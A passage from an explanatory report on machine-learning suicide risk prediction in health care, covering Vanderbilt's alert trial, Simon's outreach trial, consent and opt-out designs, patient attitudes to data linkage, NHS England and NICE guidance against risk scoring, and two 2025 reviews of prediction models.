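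Pop-ups wear doctors out, and Walsh and colleagues note that clinicians prefer passive alerts while admitting that they may overlook them. If the rates from the silent test held in these clinics, 225 pop-ups would appear for each patient who went on to attempt suicide. Doctors acted on 42% of the pop-ups, so about 540 would appear for each such patient whom a doctor chose to assess. In *Randomized Controlled Comparative Effectiveness Trial of Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support*, an early version of the trial report, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that suicide models have generally had low precision (positive predictive value).

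Responding to an alert also takes time away from the problem the patient came about, because a neurology appointment is short. A young patient interviewed by Dayal and colleagues imagined a doctor who spends a visit about a twisted ankle asking about depression, and said "it'd feel like the doctor's not listening to my problems."

An alternative is to screen every patient for suicide risk. Colin Walsh, who led the Vanderbilt team, says in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) that universal screening isn't practical in every setting, whereas VSAIL flagged only about 8% of visits. But some large health systems do screen everyone. Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026) reports that Parkland Health in Dallas began doing so in 2015, and that over five years its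 staff identified five times as many at-risk patients.

Asking patients questions also predicted suicide attempts better than the model's score did. Among patients whom Vanderbilt staff asked a standard set of questions, Wilimitis and colleagues found an AUC for attempts within 30 days of 0.82 using the answers alone, 0.73 using VSAIL alone and up to 0.89 using both. This supports using the model to decide whom to ask, as the trial did, but not using its score in place of the questions.

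### Why the ethics board waived consent

Patients entered the trial by coming to a neurology appointment. They did not give consent, because Vanderbilt's ethics board had waived the requirement at the researchers' request.

Asking patients for consent would have interfered with what the trial was measuring, because someone would have had to tell them that the study was about suicide risk. That would have raised the subject even when a doctor had seen the alert, disagreed with it and decided not to discuss it. The consent process would have prompted the same conversation in both groups, and the difference between pop-up and icon might have disappeared. For the silent test, the board had accepted the more ordinary reason that asking patients across a whole health system was not feasible.

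This argument about measurement is sound, but it does not settle whether patients would have wanted the score, which is part of the wider dispute over consent.

### No recorded events in 30 days

The researchers checked Vanderbilt's records for the 30 days after each visit. They found no suicide attempts, episodes of suicidal thoughts, psychiatric admissions or emergency visits related to mental illness in either group.

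If the scores had been calibrated, this would have been close to impossible. The average score was 3.4% among the 267 patients in the pop-up group and 3.3% among the 294 in the icon group. Multiplying and adding gives about 19 expected attempts. The silent test suggests a much lower number:

| Assumed 30-day risk of an attempt | Expected attempts among 561 patients | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
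| About 3.3%, the average score | 19 | less than 1 in 100 million |
| 0.45%, the rate in the silent test | 2.5 | about 1 in 12 |

Most of the gap is therefore probably miscalibration. Even among psychiatric emergency patients, Wilimitis and colleagues found that only 1.1% of visits were followed by a suicide attempt within 30 days, so an average risk of 3.3% among neurology outpatients is hard to believe. In the silent test, the team fitted a correction to the first five months of scores, which improved calibration over the next five. But that correction was based on hospital and emergency patients, and it may not suit neurology outpatients with an average age of 59.

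The missing episodes of suicidal thoughts are harder to explain. The hospital reports that in earlier testing one flagged patient in 23 later had suicidal thoughts, which would mean about 24 of the 561. But that rate applies to scores above 3.2%, and the trial's threshold was 2%. Even if nobody with a score between 2% and 3.2% had suicidal thoughts, the silent test would still imply about 16 cases. The difference in setting probably explains much of the gap. People come to an emergency department because of suicidal thoughts, and some come repeatedly, whereas someone who sees a neurologist about a tremor may not return within the month.

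The records can also miss events, because the researchers could see only care at Vanderbilt. A patient who went to a hospital nearer home would count as having had no event. Missed events could explain the whole gap only if the records had missed all 19 attempts, which isn't plausible, but they could easily have missed two or three.

Staff miscode events as well. *Comparison of the Victorian emergency minimum dataset (VEMD) human intent coding descriptor* examined a week of psychiatric referrals in Australian emergency departments. By clinical classification, 19% were suicide attempts, compared with no more than 11% in the coded data. Vanderbilt's researchers read medical notes as well as codes, which should have reduced this problem but could not recover an event that a patient never mentioned.

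Prevention of attempts by the alerts cannot be the main reason the alert group had no recorded events. The icon group had none either, and its doctors chose to assess patients at only 12 of 307 visits.

The trial was too small to show whether alerts prevent suicide attempts. The researchers planned for at least 75 patients in each group, enough to detect a rise in assessments from 5% to 20%. If 0.45% of flagged patients attempt suicide within 30 days and a pop-up could halve that rate, a trial would need about 10,400 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect. Recruiting them at the pace of these three clinics would take more than 18 years.

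The trial also could not show whether the alerts worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups, because the records gave no race or ethnicity for 41% of the patients and identified only 17 as Black. This was worth checking because in the silent test, one flag in 176 among Black patients preceded an attempt, compared with one in 373 among White patients.

Walsh's team recommends a trial against usual care as the next step. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* sets out a plan for one in mental health patients at three large health systems. In a stepped-wedge trial, clinics switch to the new system at different times in a random order, so those still waiting serve as the comparison.

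### Whether a doctor needs reasons for a score

A Vanderbilt neurologist who saw "elevated suicide risk score" had to decide whether to trust a random forest's prediction. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether doctors in this position are owed reasons for the prediction.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and psychiatrists prescribe lithium because experience and trials show that it works, though they still do not know exactly why it steadies mood. London argues that medicine's theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so a doctor who insists on an explanation may choose a plausible tool over a better one. He thinks a hospital should ask how reliably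 a system performs in a specific use. Walsh's team similarly compares a risk score to a laboratory or imaging result, as one more piece of information for the doctor.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warn that most explanations of complex models only approximate, after the fact, what the model did. A heat map over a chest X-ray, for example, shows which area influenced the model but not what the model found there. Doctors tend to assume that it found what they would have looked for. The researchers recommend thorough testing of models instead of reliance on such explanations.

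A list of the factors behind a suicide risk score can mislead in much the same way. If a drug and the illness it treats usually appear together in the records, a random forest can use either one to make its prediction, and the list may name the drug. A doctor might then consider stopping a drug that is helping the patient.

The comparison with lithium is a strong argument, but the evidence for VSAIL does not yet support it. Trials have shown that lithium benefits patients, while VSAIL has only a trial showing that doctors ask more questions. VSAIL's accuracy also varies a lot from place to place. *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients* (Lee, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested it on people who had gone to an emergency department with suicidal thoughts. Its AUC for an attempt within 90 days was 0.65 at Vanderbilt's own hospitals in Nashville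 and 0.55 at three rural hospitals. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, the Vanderbilt model had an AUC of 0.69 for attempts within 30 days, compared with 0.71 for existing screening and 0.84 for a model from the research network behind Gregory Simon's work.

People who want alerts to include reasons argue that a doctor who sees only a score can't tell whether it reflects something she already knows, something new, or an error in the record. For example, a neurologist may have a patient with Huntington's disease. If the score is high because of that diagnosis, the alert gives her no new information, and if she adds it to her own worry, she counts the same fact twice. If the score is high because of three recent emergency visits she hadn't heard about, the alert matters a great deal. The score might also be high because someone entered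 a diagnosis by mistake.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agrees that after-the-fact explanations mislead, but she concludes that the remedy is to build models simple enough to understand in the first place. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation cannot match a complex model perfectly, because if it did, the complex model would be unnecessary. She argues that with structured data such as diagnoses and counts of visits, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones.

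The results from Lee and colleagues fit her argument. The team searched clinical notes for signs of six problems: homelessness, financial insecurity, chronic stress, social isolation, loneliness and childhood adversity. A regression on these six alone reached an AUC of 0.73 in Nashville and 0.69 at the rural hospitals, better than VSAIL with its 800 predictors. Chronic stress had the largest weight, and a doctor can talk to a patient about stress. But the comparison somewhat favours the six factors, because the team fitted the weights for those factors to this group of patients and left VSAIL unchanged. The software that finds the six problems in the notes is also not simple.

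Patients have their own reasons for wanting an explanation. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021) that a doctor who relies on an opaque model cannot give patients the information they need to take part in decisions about their care. Patients also need an explanation to challenge a score they think is wrong.

In *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to contest the use of their data, possible bias in the system, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and the doctor. A hospital could give patients most of the information they need to do this without explaining any single score. It could tell a flagged patient which kinds of records the model uses, that fewer than 1 in 200 people with such a score had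 a recorded suicide attempt within the month, and that a doctor makes the decision. Hospitals therefore have good reason not to use an opaque method as an excuse for telling patients nothing, whether or not the law gives patients a right to an explanation.

Experiments offer only modest support for explanations as a safeguard against a model's errors. Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when shown with heat maps explaining them. When the researchers biased the model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

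In a study closer to psychiatry, *How Machine-Learning Recommendations Influence Clinician Treatment Selections* (2021), Maia Jacobs, Melanie Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Recommendations from a machine-learning model did not improve their choices on average. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a short, easily understood explanation, clinicians chose worse than they did with no help, apparently because the explanation made the bad advice more convincing.

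Both experiments used written cases and tested particular kinds of explanation, so they don't show that every explanation fails. Neither tested suicide risk scores, where the doctor can check an alert by asking the patient. An explanation might help there in a more limited way, by showing the doctor what to ask about.

### What clinicians want and what worries them

Clinicians mostly want to see the reasons for a score. Dayal and colleagues surveyed 45 paediatric clinicians at Johns Hopkins and an affiliated institute, about half of them psychologists, and interviewed eight. Interviewees wanted concrete information about how a patient's history had shaped the score, partly to judge whether it was fair to the patient. They also wanted recommended next steps, and some feared "decision paralysis" if a flag came without guidance, for example when a flagged patient refuses follow-up care.

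Of the 45, 18 thought that such tools were needed and 22 saw the ethics of prediction as a barrier. Psychologists were more likely than physicians to see ethics as a barrier (61% against 44%). Twenty-eight preferred a flag for imminent risk, shown before the visit, to one for risk over the next six months or year. Short-term flags are also the most often wrong. One paediatrician preferred too many flags to too few but added that people start ignoring them if there are too many.

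The survey was small, its participants volunteered by answering an email, and they judged a hypothetical tool. Vanderbilt's neurologists received real alerts, but few commented on them. Of their 40 comments, 32 were about whether they had screened the patient or about a negative result, and only 4 said the alert did not suit the patient.

Interviewees at Johns Hopkins also raised the issue of legal liability. One worried that clinicians would be "responsible for people that aren't right in front of us", and asked what would happen if they could not reach a flagged patient. The survey did not measure how many colleagues shared this worry.

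Vanderbilt's trial largely avoided this problem because VSAIL ran when a patient checked in, just before the doctor saw them. The team still met the hospital's lawyers before the trial to avoid creating unintended liability for clinicians. In their 2021 paper, Walsh and colleagues also suggested using scores to prioritise phone calls to high-risk patients who miss appointments, where the Johns Hopkins clinician's worry would fully apply.

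An alert leaves a record even when the patient is in the room. In 295 of the 307 visits with an icon, the clinician did not choose to assess the patient. If one of those patients had died, the family's lawyer could have asked why the doctor did nothing about a warning on the screen. A doctor who knew what the score was based on could at least have written down why she disagreed with it.

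## A trial that offered uninvited help to patients at risk

Vanderbilt's alerts prompted doctors to speak to patients who had already come to a clinic. Gregory Simon, whose team built the model behind the Washington and Minnesota pilots, instead tested writing to patients to offer help they had not asked for. His Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial randomised 18,882 adults at four American health systems. Neither of its two programmes reduced self-harm, and more patients harmed themselves in the group offered one of them than in the group offered neither.

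### Randomised first, asked later

The researchers found patients through their own answers to the PHQ-9 depression form, not through a machine-learning score. Patients qualified if they had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on "more than half the days" or "nearly every day". So they had told a clinic about these thoughts but had not asked for anything further.

*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. Each week a computer searched the records for adults who had given one of those answers, belonged to the health system's insurance plan and had used the system's patient portal, the website where patients exchange messages with their clinics. It left out people who had asked not to receive research invitations. It immediately assigned each remaining person at random to usual care or to an offer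 of one of the two programmes.

This is a version of the Zelen design, which the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed in 1979. Researchers usually get people's consent before randomising them, but in a Zelen design they randomise everyone eligible and seek consent only from those they offer something new. Simon's team never contacted the usual-care group, who did not know that the trial existed.

The team chose this design because a health system needs to know what happens to everyone it writes to, including people who ignore the message. A trial of volunteers would show only how outreach works for people who want it. For the same reason, the researchers compared patients by the group the computer had assigned them to, whether or not they took part.

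American rules let researchers skip consent only if a study carries no more than minimal risk, and ethics boards questioned whether a trial of people at risk of suicide could qualify. The team replied that the rule concerns the risk a study adds. Patients in usual care would get the treatment they would have had anyway, and the others would be offered one of two programmes, which they could decline. The team acknowledged that either programme might harm some people.

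### The two programmes

In the invitation, the team expressed concern, described the programme and explained that it was voluntary research. Patients who did not reply got a reminder, and the team repeated the invitation after four and eight weeks, then stopped. Some people consulted about the plan thought repeated messages were intrusive, while others thought the effort was too weak for patients in danger. The team settled on three rounds as a compromise, with advice from people who had been suicidal.

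In care management, a clinician sent regular questionnaires that rated the patient's current risk from 0 to 5. The advice for a score of 1 was to have an appointment within a month. For a score of 3 it was to see a mental health specialist within two weeks, and for a 5, within two working days. The care manager also told the patient's own clinicians.

Skills training was an online course in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a structured treatment that combines individual and group sessions. Patients learned to observe the present without judging it, to observe a painful emotion in the same way, to act against the urge an emotion brings, and to pace their breathing. A coach sent encouragement and reminders.

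Both programmes lasted up to a year and came on top of usual care.

### More self-harm after the offer of skills training

The main results come from *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), by Simon, Susan Shortreed and colleagues. The figure for taking part beyond nine months comes from Simon and Shortreed's 2021 presentation of the trial, *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*.

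| | Usual care | Offered care management | Offered skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Ever took part | – | 31% | 39% |
| Took part beyond nine months | – | 17% | 2% |
| Harmed themselves within 18 months | 162 (3.1%) | 172 (3.3%) | 206 (3.9%) |
| Hazard ratio against usual care (97.5% interval) | – | 1.07 (0.84–1.37) | 1.29 (1.02–1.64) |

The percentages are adjusted for patients who left the insurance plan early. The paper's abstract gives 3.27% for usual care, the same as for care management, but the counts are consistent with the 3.1% reported in NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022).

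Patients offered skills training harmed themselves at a rate about 29% higher than patients in usual care, or roughly one more person with recorded self-harm for every 120 offered the course. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, so the true increase could be very small. Only 45 of the 540 events were deaths, too few to compare suicides usefully.

The result for care management is less alarming but still discouraging. Health system leaders had told the team they were unlikely to adopt a programme unless it cut risk by about a quarter (a hazard ratio of 0.75), and the lower end of the confidence interval for care management was 0.84.

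### Why an offer of help might do harm

The programme may have changed how much self-harm was recorded. Patients in touch with a coach might be more willing to seek treatment after harming themselves, or to admit that an injury was deliberate. The team had planned two checks for this. The first counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, where patients have less choice about seeking care, and gave a hazard ratio of 1.34. The second added injuries that staff might have failed to recognise as self-harm, and gave a hazard ratio of 1.17. Both confidence intervals included 1. Better recording may explain part of the increase, but the first check makes it unlikely to explain all of it.

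The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* quotes the researchers' suggestion that such limited programmes may have left some patients dissatisfied and "more discouraged." In both programmes, patients who started and stopped within three months had the highest risk of self-harm, and those who declined had the lowest.

That pattern is weak evidence, because people who drop out may have been in worse trouble to begin with. Simon warned in the protocol that any comparison by participation would be biased. But the dropout rates fit the idea that a brief, disappointing contact does harm. About 26% of the skills group started and then stopped within three months, compared with 5% of the care management group, so any such harm would have been more common in the skills group.

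Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) reports an editorial by Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon of Columbia University, who argued that the problem may have been how the team delivered the help, not the therapies behind it. Full DBT has reduced repeat self-harm among people who volunteered for it, whereas this course had no group sessions and taught only four skills. The Mental Elf's reviewer compared this to taking single questions from a questionnaire and expecting them to work alone. Simon and Shortreed themselves asked "Did we skip a step?", because they had gone straight from trials of a few hundred motivated patients to thousands of people who had never asked to join.

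This is a better defense of DBT than of outreach. A health system that searches its records will find thousands of people, and it can't offer most of them a year of intensive therapy. The trial tested the kind of help a system could afford to send to all of them.

Stanley and Dixon also argued that the trial was probably too small, because most people with suicidal thoughts never harm themselves. Self-harm was rarer than the 3.8% the team had planned for. But the main risk of a small trial is missing a benefit, and the confidence interval for care management rules out the benefit that health systems wanted. Having too few patients also doesn't readily explain an increase in self-harm.

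Simon concluded that outreach needs immediate feedback, so that staff can tell how a patient is taking a message and stop if it isn't helping. He and his colleagues maintained that the findings were not a reason to avoid looking for patients at risk. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *Study at a Glance*, an official summary, states that presenting the programmes to people who were not seeking them "may not have been helpful."

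VA's evaluators found fewer recorded suicide attempts after clinicians reviewed flagged veterans' care and phoned them, but they didn't randomise anyone. A call from a clinician who can change the patient's treatment may work better than a portal message. Simon's result still undermines an assumption behind most risk prediction, that offering help benefits patients who are at risk and doesn't harm those who aren't.

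### How respect for refusals distorted the safety checks

A safety board checked three times a year for signs that either programme was raising the risk of self-harm. The ethics board at Kaiser Permanente Washington had ruled that these checks could not use the outcomes of patients who actively refused a programme. Patients in usual care were not offered a programme, so none of them could be excluded for refusing.

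The checks therefore compared all of the usual-care patients with programme groups that left out the patients who had refused, who turned out to have the lowest risk. This made both programmes look more dangerous than they were. A warning signal appeared at the last check. After programmers got permission to add the refusers back, the signal fell below the threshold for concern, and the safety board advised the team to finish enrolling patients. The final analysis still found more self-harm in the skills group.

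Simon and Shortreed said that leaving out patients who refused had seemed a reasonable compromise between protecting patients and respecting their choices, but that they now think it was a mistake. A patient who declines a service may still be content for researchers to measure whether it harms people, but under the ethics board's rule, one refusal covered both.

### A trial of the model itself

*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that does use a risk score. Kaiser Permanente Northwest, HealthPartners and Henry Ford Health in Detroit planned to introduce the model from Simon's research network in their mental health clinics. The clinics start using it in random order, in two or three waves three to six months apart. Every patient seen at a participating clinic is in the trial.

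The model changes what happens when the questionnaire finds nothing:

| At a mental health visit | Usual care | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patient reports frequent suicidal thoughts | Full risk assessment | Full risk assessment |
| Patient reports none, or skips the form, and has no flag | May end there | May end there |
| Patient reports none, or skips the form, but has a flag | No flag exists, so may end there | Full risk assessment |

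In the last row, a patient who has answered no, or declined to answer, gets a second, more detailed set of questions because of a score. The researchers expect this to find people who hide their risk, do not recognise it or are unsure about it. The patient can still refuse the second set. Treatment then depends on the clinician's judgement, and the model has no part in it under the protocol.

The researchers stress this limit because patients and clinicians had worried about coercion. The limit is only partly reassuring, since an assessment that confirms a serious risk can lead to an emergency department visit or a hospital admission, and some patients will be assessed only because of the flag.

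The main outcome is suicide attempts, fatal or not, within 90 and 180 days of a visit. The team will also count risk assessments, safety plans, follow-up contacts, emergency visits and hospital stays. The Vanderbilt trial measured only whether doctors asked about suicide risk. Enrolment was due to end in July 2025, so the 180-day follow-up would end in early 2026.

Two features could make any benefit hard to see. All three systems already had suicide prevention programmes (Henry Ford's dates from 2001), so the model has to improve on fairly good care. Clinicians who ask more questions may also record more attempts. However, the offer of help comes from a clinician the patient has chosen to visit, which avoids the main weakness of Simon's portal messages.

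### Scoring people without asking

Patients in Simon's trial could not decline until the researchers had searched their records, randomised them and written to them. A hospital could ask permission earlier, either before it scores a patient's risk or before it contacts the patient, and the arguments differ for each.

The argument for scoring patients without their consent rests partly on clinics' existing duty of care. If a patient writes on a form that she thinks about death nearly every day and the clinic does nothing, it has failed her. Supporters argue that the same duty applies when a patient's record shows a pattern of diagnoses and emergency visits that would worry a doctor who had time to read all of it.

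Scoring also resembles routine chart review. Clinics search records for overdue tests and dangerous drug combinations without asking each patient, and few people object. Simon (2018) compared predictive models to a warning light in a car, which he is glad to have but which doesn't make him take his hands off the wheel. On this view, a score adds to a doctor's attention, and the doctor still makes the decisions.

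In the Hastings Center's *Ethical Considerations for Using AI to Predict Suicide Risk*, Faith Wershba imagines a patient who has blood taken for routine tests and later learns that the laboratory also checked her genetic risk of breast cancer. The doctor already had the sample, just as a hospital already has the record, but the patient did not expect anyone to use it that way. Wershba notes that some patients might want a hospital to screen them but not want to know the result, and others might not want anyone to make the prediction.

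Her example shows the limits of comparing risk prediction to chart review. A search for overdue tests finds a fact already in the chart, whereas a risk score adds a new claim about the patient's mind, which is usually wrong if a doctor reads it as a forecast. Doctors may see the flag years later and treat the patient differently, and a patient who doesn't know about it cannot dispute it. Suicide also carries a stigma that an overdue blood test does not.

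The strongest objection to asking first is that people in danger may not reply. As Wershba says, an opt-in system would miss patients who never hear of it or who feel uneasy about monitoring. As a rough guide to how many, about 44% of patients in each programme group of Simon's trial answered none of the three invitations.

### Opt-in, opt-out and notice

Hospitals have three main ways to involve patients in the decision to score them:

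| | If the patient does nothing | Can the patient refuse? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | No score | Yes, by not agreeing | Leaves out people in danger who don't reply |
| Opt-out | The hospital scores the patient | Yes, by saying so | Fails if patients don't know about it |
| Notice only | The hospital scores the patient | No | Gives information without a choice |

If patients had responded to a request about scoring as they did to Simon's invitations, an opt-in policy would have covered between 31% and 39% of them. An opt-out policy would have covered about 78% to 87%, because 22% declined care management and 13% declined skills training. Patients who declined had the lowest risk of self-harm, and those who did not respond had a higher risk. A hospital that excludes only patients who refuse may therefore miss few of the people it most wants to find, while one that also excludes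 those who do not respond would miss many more.

The comparison is limited because all of these patients had already disclosed suicidal thoughts, and they declined a service rather than a risk score. People who hide such thoughts might refuse scoring for different reasons. Still, the comparison is a better guide than the usual assumption that those who refuse are the ones in most danger.

An opt-out system is fair only if patients know what they can refuse. The health systems in Simon's trial told members in their privacy notices that researchers might use their records, and the team left out anyone who had asked not to get research invitations. Few people read such notices closely. Wershba says she signs consent forms for data use without fully understanding them. A short, separate explanation at registration, with a box to tick for refusal, would inform patients better than another paragraph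 in a long form.

### Contacting people without asking

Contacting patients needs a stronger justification than scoring their risk, because contact affects them directly. Simon's team justified waiving consent by arguing that offering help carried minimal risk. The skills training result casts doubt on that argument for low-intensity offers. The harm was detected only because the trial was randomised. A health system that had launched the course for everyone would probably have seen thousands of sign-ups and concluded that it was going well.

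A hospital that asks a high-risk patient for permission to get in touch has already contacted them. It can avoid this by asking all patients, before it has scored anyone, whether they would accept a call or message about their mental health and from whom. Some would change their minds in a crisis, in either direction, and many would leave the question blank. For those patients, a conversation at the next appointment, as in the three-system trial, is less intrusive than a message from a stranger.

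### What patients say about credit and court records

The patients in Yarborough's interviews mostly accepted scoring from medical records. Penfold, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptability of linking individual credit, financial, and public records data*, asked about adding more sensitive data on bankruptcies, foreclosures, divorces and arrests, which companies such as Equifax sell. About one in five suicide attempts comes from a person with a low predicted risk, and the researchers think that such financial and legal events might help explain why. They did not test whether the data would improve predictions.

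The team wrote to 7,720 members of Kaiser Permanente Washington, and 743 responded. In each of 12 rounds, participants chose between programmes that differed in the data used, the detail in the alert, who received it and how often the health system asked permission. They could also choose to use only health care data. About 65% of respondents were willing to link outside data, and 35% strongly preferred that the health system use medical records alone.

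Trust in Kaiser Permanente was the strongest predictor of willingness. About 68% of the willing group trusted it at least a fair amount with their financial, legal and family information, compared with 3% of those in the private group who answered.

Majority support was often conditional. Before the survey described any safeguards, 67% of participants called the use of financial data acceptable or potentially acceptable, but only 21% chose plain "acceptable". The share choosing plain "acceptable" was 35% for legal records and 47% for family records.

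The researchers expected people with painful histories to be more guarded, but found they were less so. In the willing group, 49% had attempted suicide or been personally affected by someone else's attempt, compared with 37% of the private group. People of colour were less likely than white participants to reject the use of legal records (17% versus 26%), although the researchers had thought unfair treatment by the courts might put them off.

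The response rate was 9.6%, so 65% is probably too high for members as a whole. People who distrust Kaiser Permanente are less likely to answer its letter about their credit history, and distrust was the trait that most clearly distinguished the private group.

Participants who accepted linkage still wanted control over it. Both groups preferred a system that asks permission every time it uses the data to one that asks once, and both disliked alerts about raised risk that go to an emergency contact as well as a doctor. The willing group preferred that only the doctor get the alert, while the private group most wanted it to go to the patient. The researchers built the willing group's preference into the programme they suggest.

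## England's advice against scoring patients who have self-harmed

The American programmes all use some measure of risk to decide whom to approach. Official advice in England is to stop choosing patients this way. The advice appears in *Self-harm* (2022), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatment, and in *Staying safe from suicide* (April 2025), from NHS England, which leads the service.

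### What clinicians should stop doing, and what should replace it

The NICE guideline covers people of any age who have harmed themselves. It advises clinicians not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. It also advises against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk for either purpose. The guideline is not binding, but NICE expects professionals to take it fully into account.

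NICE recommends basing care on patients' needs instead of a score. A mental health professional should talk to every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm, without waiting for medical treatment to finish. They discuss why it happened, what the patient wants, what could change and what is coming up in the patient's life. The professional uses this to write a risk formulation, which describes how the person's circumstances, difficulties and strengths affect their safety. The patient gets a copy of the care plan. NICE also tells clinicians to offer adults a talking therapy based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), usually for 4 to 10 sessions.

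NHS England gives the example of Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed. He is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks, has a migraine or feels he is a burden, while his closeness to his brother and his hope of starting a new business make him less likely to. A model might also use his drinking, but only to raise his risk score. The formulation suggests what to do and whom to involve, and Jamil can correct it. This avoids most of the secrecy that critics of risk scores object to, but it helps only people who are already talking to a clinician.

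NHS England's guidance applies to every mental health practitioner in England, whether or not the patient has self-harmed. It would leave little room for a programme like REACH VET. The guidance's main argument is that 17 people die by suicide in the UK each day, five of them in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. One bereaved parent described an assessment of "three crude questions from a checklist" that rated their son low risk the day before he died.

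This is a strong reason not to give patients less care because of a low rating, but it doesn't prove that the ratings are uninformative. If 95% of patients had a low rating and 80% of the deaths were among them, the other 5% would be dying at nearly five times the rate of the low-rated group. The figure also describes the ratings staff now give, often using checklists, not the output of statistical models.

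NHS England also argues that suicidal impulses can change within minutes. This is a stronger objection to a label that stays on a patient's file for months than to a model that estimates risk over 90 days without predicting the exact day.

### Little evidence behind a firm rule

NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) was meant to cover machine learning. The reviewers looked for studies that compared risk assessment with no assessment, or with assessment plus formulation, and found none. Because nothing better was available, they included two English studies that did not meet the review's criteria. One compared assessments by emergency staff with assessments by mental health staff, the other compared nurses with psychiatrists, and neither tested a statistical model.

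The committee therefore relied mainly on its members' experience. Members had seen services refuse some treatments to people not rated high risk, and they worried that services would use inaccurate tools to justify more refusals. The committee considered asking for research on machine learning but decided that new evidence was unlikely to change practice.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), psychiatry researchers at Oxford, argue in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that the advice is too firm for the evidence behind it. They say NICE looked only for studies of what happens when a service adopts a tool, which are scarce throughout medicine, and so left out a large literature on how well the tools predict. They also criticise NHS England for extending the rule to all mental health patients without a new evidence review. They agree that denial of care is a real danger, but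 say nobody has tested whether tools lead to it more often than clinicians' judgement does.

American guidance is less definite. According to Seyedsalehi and Fazel, the 2024 guideline from the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense supports screening with validated tools and leaves the effect of prediction models on suicide as a question for further research.

These criticisms of the process are fair, but they don't show that the committee was wrong about accuracy, which two large reviews examined in the autumn of 2025.

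### Two reviews of the same field

Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine-learning models, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, depending on the outcome and study design. The 82% came from case-control studies, in which researchers pick people with and without the outcome and compare them. In cohort studies of self-harm, which follow a whole group of patients, sensitivity was 46%.

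At the base rates typical of the cohort studies, the positive predictive value was between 6% and 17%. For a model at the top of the observed range, as strong as the one in the earlier example, the team calculated values of 0.1% for suicide in the general population, 17% for suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm and 66% for repeated self-harm in that year.

Even the 66% did not persuade them, because a clinician discharging a patient needs to know the risk over the next days or weeks, when the base rate is much lower. They concluded that the models are too inaccurate for screening and for allocating treatment. They judged that the models met one of 12 standard principles for a screening programme and partly met another. They saw no compelling reason to change the guidelines and recommended that every patient treated in hospital for self-harm get a needs assessment, treatment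 for whatever risks can be changed, and effective aftercare.

*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) examined 167 models, both simpler regressions and machine learning. Only 14 (8%) had undergone external validation, which tests a model on people outside the data used to build it. All 167 development studies and 27 of the 29 external validations were at high risk of bias. Most had too few patients with the outcome, and few checked calibration properly. Like the Catalan model, a quarter of the models were trained on data with an artificially high share of cases, and researchers rescaled only one of these afterwards.

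Five models nevertheless ranked patients well and had adequate calibration in external validation. One was OxMIS, which Seena Fazel's group at Oxford developed to estimate the risk that a person with severe mental illness will die by suicide within a year. Its predictions matched observed rates well overall but were too high for the few patients with a predicted risk above 5%. The two external validations of OxMIS were the only ones in the review at low risk of bias.

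The other four came from Gregory Simon's team and predict suicide attempts or deaths within 90 days of a visit, with separate models for mental health clinics and general medical care. The attempt models were well calibrated in the first validation, though one underestimated risk at a new centre until researchers adjusted it. The death models overestimated risk two- to fourfold for the top 0.5% of scores, which is a serious flaw for a programme that acts only on the highest scores.

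| | Spittal and colleagues | Seyedsalehi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | 53 studies of machine learning, to April 2025 | 167 models of any statistical type, developed by late 2021, with validations to October 2024 |
| Main test | How many flags are right, and how many cases the model misses | How well the model ranks people, and whether its percentages are accurate |
| Low risk of bias | 3 of 53 studies | No development study, 2 of 29 external validations |
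| Advice | Do not score; assess and help everyone | Stop building new models; test and update the best ones |

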